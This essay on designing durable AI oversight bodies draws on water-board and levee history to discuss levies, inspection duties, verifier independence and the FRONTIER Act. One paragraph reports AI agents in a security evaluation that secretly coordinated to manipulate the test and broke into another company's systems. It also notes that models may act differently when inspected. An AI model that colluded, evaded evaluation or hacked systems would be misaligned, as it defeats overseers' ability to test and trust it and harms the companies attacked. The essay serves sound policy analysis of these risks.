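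A well-kept dike can lead to larger losses. The American geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood defences encourage people to build on land that can still flood. Researchers call this the "levee effect". The term also covers complacency, where people behind a levee stop preparing for a flood they no longer expect.

Suppose a new levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5% to 1%. If the property behind it is worth 100 and a flood destroys it all, the average yearly loss falls from 5 to 1. But if people then build until the property is worth 600, the average yearly loss rises to 6, and a single flood does six times as much damage.

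Governments may even plan for such building. The planner Raymond Burby reported in 2006 that the Corps had expected 79% of the benefits of its New Orleans hurricane project to come from new development. In a 2020 study, Ferdous and colleagues compared areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh that had different levels of flood protection. The better-protected areas had become more densely populated and had a higher death rate in the 2017 flood. This fits the levee effect but doesn't prove it, since the areas may have differed in other ways.

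It is also hard to tell whether levees attract building or growing towns attract levees. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding et al., 2023) found that building in the United States had sped up behind new levees, but this effect had weakened in recent decades. So the levee effect depends partly on policy. Dutch flood standards, for example, already take such growth into account.

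Official testing of AI could have a similar effect if a good result led hospitals or banks to rely on a model for more than the test had covered. The test might still be worth having, but its standard would need to rise as people depended more on the model.

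## Designing an AI oversight body to last

Dutch law can require a stronger dike when more people move in behind it, because engineers can measure both the dike and the water. AI oversight has no comparable measurements, and it differs from flood defence in other ways that limit how much we can learn from water boards.

### Where the comparison weakens

Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model the way anyone can check the height of the tide at Venice. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill on the most powerful models, would require assessors to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. Two honest assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh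 that risk. The bill's computing threshold is easier to check, since it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the amount of computing used is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

Inspection can still work without a way to measure risk. Medieval inspectors could not calculate a dike's probability of failure, but they could see whether a landholder had neglected it. An AI inspector can likewise check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, fixed the faults they revealed and opened its records. The modern Dutch practice of writing a numerical safety standard into law would not yet work for AI.

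Unlike a dike, an AI model might also behave differently when an inspector is present. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and organised efforts to manipulate the evaluation. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to learn more about the evaluation. In New Orleans, inspectors who looked only at the surface of the canal walls missed the weakness underneath. Looking only at a model's test answers is riskier still, because the model might be manipulating the test.

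AI tests also age much faster than dikes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. An inspector who came once a year would see only about one model in six before its release. The lesson that still applies is to make the duty to inspect permanent and the tests replaceable. Holland kept its inspection rounds for centuries while the dikes grew and the rules for maintaining them changed.

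A landholder could escape a dike duty only by giving up the land, but an AI developer can leave a country and take its models, staff and revenue with it. Lawmakers can adapt the old rule by attaching the duty to something the developer can't take, such as the right to sell to the country's customers. This works better for a country with a large market than for one with a small market, which might lose access to the models and still be exposed to the danger from them. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but a government can check that use only at companies over which it has some power.

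AI developers know more about their models than their overseers do, and have far more money. Medieval landholders had no such advantage over the people who inspected their dikes. New Orleans and modern Venice are closer comparisons, because in both places the overseer relied on the builder's engineers. Their experience suggests that independent expertise matters more in overseeing AI than in overseeing an ordinary polder.

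Finally, a landholder could walk to the local water board's meetings, but an AI failure could harm people anywhere, most of whom can't vote in the countries where the developers are based. No elected board could represent everyone at risk. As with the water boards, though, someone who stands to lose from a failure needs a way to force action. Published findings, courts and foreign governments can each provide some of that pressure.

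No AI oversight body has used the following arrangements for long enough to show whether they work. The case for them is inferred from the water boards, and survivorship bias may make some of the precedents look more successful than they were.

### A levy that survives a departure

Dutch water boards have a dependable income because they levy their own tax, but in Flanders the largest payers kept such a tax low. A levy could give an AI oversight body a dependable income, with less risk of the largest developers keeping it low, if the law set the formula, capped what any one developer paid and required a reserve.

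Suppose a hypothetical oversight body needs $200 million a year. Under its funding formula, developers A, B and C owe 50%, 30% and 20% of the budget, or $100 million, $60 million and $40 million. The law also caps any one contributor's share at 30%, or $60 million. A and B therefore pay $60 million each, C pays $40 million, and general taxation covers the remaining $40 million. If one developer leaves, the other two divide the whole budget in proportion to their old shares, but the cap still applies.

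| Who leaves | A pays | B pays | C pays | General taxation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $60 million | $60 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| A | – | $60 million | $60 million | $80 million |
| B | $60 million | – | $57 million | $83 million |
| C | $60 million | $60 million | – | $80 million |

Without the cap, A's departure would double the other two bills, to $120 million for B and $80 million for C. Both would then have a strong reason to leave too or to lobby for a smaller budget. With the cap, B pays no more than before and C pays $20 million more. The cap also weakens A's threats, because A can take away only $60 million by leaving, instead of $100 million.

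Taxpayers have to make up the difference, and a legislature may take time to agree to that. If C's bill can't change until the following year, the body is short $60 million in the first year and $40 million in the second, so it needs a reserve of $100 million. Saving that at $10 million a year would take ten years, so the government would probably have to provide much of the reserve at the start. The law would also have to specify what the money is for, since the Orleans Levee Board had funds to spare but never moved its emergency centre to safety. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

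The cap has drawbacks. A owes half the budget under the formula but pays less than a third, so the public subsidises the largest developer. If B and C merged, they would pay a combined $60 million instead of $100 million. And a body that gets a fifth of its money from general taxation has to please politicians as well as developers. Raising the cap would make the body less dependent on the legislature but more dependent on one company. With both sources, at least neither can cut off all of the body's funding alone.

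The main objection to any levy on developers is that they will try to control how much they pay. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies out of the fund's management and have a publicly accountable body approve its budget and fees. Their model is the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Those companies must by law pay the board's fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. American drug companies have also helped pay for government reviews of their products since 1992, and New York plans a similar charge on developers.

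Voluntary funding is weaker, even with good safeguards. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. The money was meant to last six years, and the board still relies on Meta to add more.

### A duty to inspect

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the government. A developer would count as very large if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The verifier would have to report at least every six months. If it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to submit a new report. The government could order an extra assessment at any time.

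Scheduled inspections with extra ones triggered by specific events suit AI better than a fixed schedule alone, since a dangerous ability may appear the week after an inspection. The schedule is still useful because it means someone must look even when nothing seems wrong. Illinois has already passed a law with a simpler cycle, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

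Regular inspections can turn into a ritual, as they did in New Orleans. An AI oversight body could guard against this by examining a few subjects in depth each round, without announcing them beforehand. It would miss more in any one round, but developers could not know which parts of their work were safe to neglect.

Inspectors also need access to the companies they inspect. The bill would require developers to give verifiers unredacted records and access to staff, and verifiers would have to describe any limits on what they could examine. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator find that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

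Even full access is of little use if nobody kept records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. An inspector can still see a neglected dike, but the reasons for releasing a model may survive only in people's memories, which are unreliable after an accident. Developers could object that constant record-keeping slows their work and creates evidence for lawsuits, so a sensible rule might cover only major decisions, such as whether to release a model or override a warning.

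### Who chooses the inspector

The misread floodwall test in New Orleans shows why the inspector should be separate from the builder. American law bars financial auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want AI verifiers to follow the same rule.

The FRONTIER Act would separate the two roles less fully. A verifier would recommend corrections and then give an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate, so it would partly be judging its own advice. The advantage is that whoever finds a fault often knows best how to fix it. For the most serious faults, a second verifier could check the repair.

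Plans for licensed private verifiers have changed quickly. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described an early version, in which companies would volunteer for testing by outside panels and gain some legal immunity if they met safety standards. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the idea, sets out the full model in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Government sets the standards, licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in. California passed a voluntary scheme in September 2026. The Virginia General Assembly was more cautious, and its *Chapter 426* ordered a study that had to examine the cost.

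The FRONTIER Act would go further by making verification compulsory for the largest developers. OpenAI, one of those developers, supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This support doesn't prove the bill is weak, since a careful developer could want rules that also bind its competitors, and any developer might prefer one federal law to several state ones. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee, so it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

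The bill's biggest weakness is that each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, expects competition to work better here. It argues that no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier, and that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work.

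Whether the threat of losing its licence is enough to make a verifier report faults depends on how often the government would discover bad work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier has four clients, each paying $10 million a year, and finds a serious fault at one of them. If it reports the fault, there is a 30% chance that the client will switch to a competitor, which costs the verifier an average of $3 million in a year's fees. If it hides the fault, there is a 5% chance that the government will find out and revoke its licence, which costs an average of $2 million. Hiding the fault is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 7.5%. A verifier with ten such clients would lose more fees with its licence, so hiding the fault would stop being cheaper once the chance of discovery rose above 3%.

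Many verifiers would report the fault anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. But the need to keep their licence would have to be the main incentive, since the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct.

Kalkar and colleagues would remove the client's threat altogether. Companies would pay into a common fund, and its administrator would assign the verifiers, comparing prices only among bids of sufficient quality. A company could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest but could not pick its own. This design is better than the bill's, but it creates a new target for lobbying. Whoever captured the administrator could influence every inspection, so the administrator would need outside supervision as much as the verifiers do.

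### Seats and expertise

A limit on industry seats might help where a board decides by vote, though it would have done little in late medieval Flanders, where the largest landowners didn't need seats to control spending. AI companies could give the oversight body technical advice but have no vote on its budget, findings or choice of inspectors. The Dutch experience with reserved seats suggests leaving the number of seats open to revision, since the groups that pay and the risks they create will change.

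Developers could reasonably object that a board without them would make impractical rules. The board would need its own experts to judge when that complaint was justified. Stix warns that a body with no technical facilities gives influence to whoever can tell it what the technology can do. She recommends that AI institutions be able to run their own tests and measurements, and points out that even a body that relies on outside experts needs staff who know what to ask them.

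An AI oversight body could follow the Venetian Republic by rotating its board members, to prevent any group from becoming entrenched, and offering permanent posts to the people who run its tests. Those people would need regular time for research, because their knowledge, like the tests, would otherwise soon be out of date.

Hiring qualified evaluators is the hard part. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool is small and overlaps with the developers' own staff and contractors. Critics they cite worry about a "monoculture" of people who share friends, employers and ideas about risk. Higher pay would attract more evaluators without making the group more varied. Recruiting people from fields such as aviation safety or medicine and training them in AI could do both, though it would take years.

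Even if the government left AI testing to others, it would still need people who could tell which tests worked. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress should license private verifiers instead of funding CAISI to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. That is a good reason to have several teams working on them. The Foundation for American Innovation, which also likes competing verifiers, still wants the government to keep a strong measurement capability of its own.

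Evaluators increasingly use AI in their own work, which creates another kind of dependence. Törnberg points out that AI agents that seem independent may share an underlying model and make the same mistakes. An oversight body that used one developer's model to check another model, whether from the same developer or a different one, could mistake agreement between the models for confirmation.

### Outside audit and a backstop

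Like England's drainage boards, an AI body needs an auditor whose money and staff come from elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would give part of this job to the Government Accountability Office, which would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues want a supervisor to re-examine some of the verifiers' work, including randomly chosen cases and any that drew credible complaints.

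Auditors can also fail, especially if they check whether a verifier completed its forms but not whether its tests could detect anything. Adding another auditor to check the first wouldn't solve this, because the second could make the same mistake. The money would be better spent on having a second team repeat a few tests from scratch.

An audit is useful only if someone can act on it and, unlike the count of Flanders, has a reason to. The AI bill would make the commerce secretary the backstop, with the power to suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. If the developer challenged an order, the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing.

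These limits reduce the risk of a temporary intervention becoming a permanent takeover, as happened to some French drainage associations. But keeping a dangerous model off the market for a year would take about four separate findings. The larger problem is that the secretary also has to promote American business, and the bill would bar other federal officials from restricting a model on the same grounds. An earlier draft from June 2026 would have let state and federal attorneys general ask a court to block a release, according to the Washington Examiner piece. Letting several officials start cases is a better safeguard than relying on one who may have reasons to wait, though developers would face more groundless cases.

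### One body or several

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on the same risks, and its summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. That would put most American oversight of frontier models in one place.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade and environmental agreements to compare a single international body with several separate ones. A central body can be powerful. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization. A central body also saves money, since separate bodies each have to hire scarce experts. But central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91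 months to agree on a 38% cut. A single body also gives lobbyists one target, and its failure could discredit later attempts.

Scattered bodies have the opposite problems. Companies and governments can choose whichever body is weakest, which Cihon and colleagues call forum shopping. Forum shopping can also help campaigners who are stuck in one forum, as it did when they moved to another to get a treaty banning landmines. Having many bodies also favors powerful groups, because smaller ones can't afford to send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a good central body would be an improvement, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than having none.

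The history of water boards gives reasons both for and against centralising oversight. Small bodies in Zeeland and on IJsselmonde were too poor or too slow to adapt, while in New Orleans one powerful designer's mistake affected the whole city. These cases suggest centralising what needs scale, such as laboratories, specialist staff and the levy, while keeping auditors, courts and some other investigators independent.

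Stix describes four possible roles for an AI institution: coordinating other bodies, analysing developments, drafting policy, and investigating whether people follow the rules. One institution could combine several of these, and Stix leaves open whether the investigator should also punish violations. A body that did both drafting and investigating would understand its own rules better, but would find it harder to admit that they were bad. Separating at least these two roles would let investigators report that a rule wasn't working without criticising themselves.

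If Congress passes the bill, it could keep some of this protection by letting states inspect developers under the federal standard. Developers would then follow one set of rules, and a state could still act if the federal office was short of money or under pressure. But developers would face more inspectors, and states would have to recruit experts, who are already scarce.

### Review without an expiry date

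An oversight body meant to last still has to change. Cihon and colleagues mention periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses as ways to keep institutions adaptable. A sunset clause ends an institution or a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. But in an oversight body, such a clause gives a great deal of power to anyone who can delay the renewal vote.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a legislature reviews an oversight body every five years. Each time, there is an 85% chance that it votes to keep the body, a 5% chance that it votes to close it, and a 10% chance that it doesn't vote. If the law closes the body when there is no vote, the body has a 38% chance of lasting 30 years (0.85^6). If the law keeps it open, the chance is 74% (0.95^6). The legislators have the same opinions in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what happens when they don't vote.

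An expiry date makes more sense for a trial than for a permanent body. According to Fathom, Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and a University of Connecticut institute will advise on whether to make the programme permanent. A permanent body could have the same kind of outside review but continue by default. It could then hire people for longer than a renewal deadline would allow.

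If an oversight body continues by default, its rules do too, so the rules need their own expiry dates. A test might lapse after a year unless the body showed that it still detected something. The FRONTIER Act has several provisions like this. The government would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods became obsolete, and review the requirements for developers' safety plans every year.

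But the bill's process for updating its coverage has a flaw. Every two years, officials would review the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that decide which developers the bill covers, and they could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would allow for inflation and for larger models that turned out to be harmless. But if better methods let a small company train a dangerous model with less computing power, officials would need a new act of Congress to cover that company. The Army Corps failed to update its model storm although it could have, whereas these officials would be legally barred from lowering the thresholds.

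### When the body is no longer needed

A permanent body can outlive its usefulness and may then fill its time with other business, as the Orleans Levee Board did. An AI oversight body in that position might invent work to justify its budget, or impose costs that new competitors, unlike large developers, could not afford. It might also block a better arrangement, a danger Cihon and colleagues list for an ineffective central institution.

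These are good reasons to make closure possible, but it is hard to say what should trigger it. Flemish owners cut spending during calm decades, but an absence of accidents would be a poor test for closing an AI oversight body. It could mean that the danger had passed, that inspectors were preventing accidents, or that everyone had been lucky. Reviewers would learn more by asking whether inspections still uncovered serious faults, whether developers fixed those faults only because they were forced to, and whether another body could do the work just as well.

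If inspections find nothing important for several rounds, reviewers could plant known faults in a few test systems. Inspectors who missed the faults would need better methods, but if they caught them and still found nothing important in real models, that would be some evidence that the body could shrink. The body could then inspect less often while keeping its legal powers, its records and a small expert staff, which would be slow to rebuild after an accident.

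The law could also protect an AI oversight body's duties more firmly than the body itself. Dutch mergers abolished water boards but not the duty to maintain their dikes. A legislature could likewise be allowed to merge or close an AI body only after naming a successor for each duty or publicly explaining why it was no longer needed. The body's reserve would go to the successor, or back to the developers and taxpayers if there was none. A government could still abolish the body for a bad reason, but it would have to do so openly and say who, if anyone, would inspect the models next.
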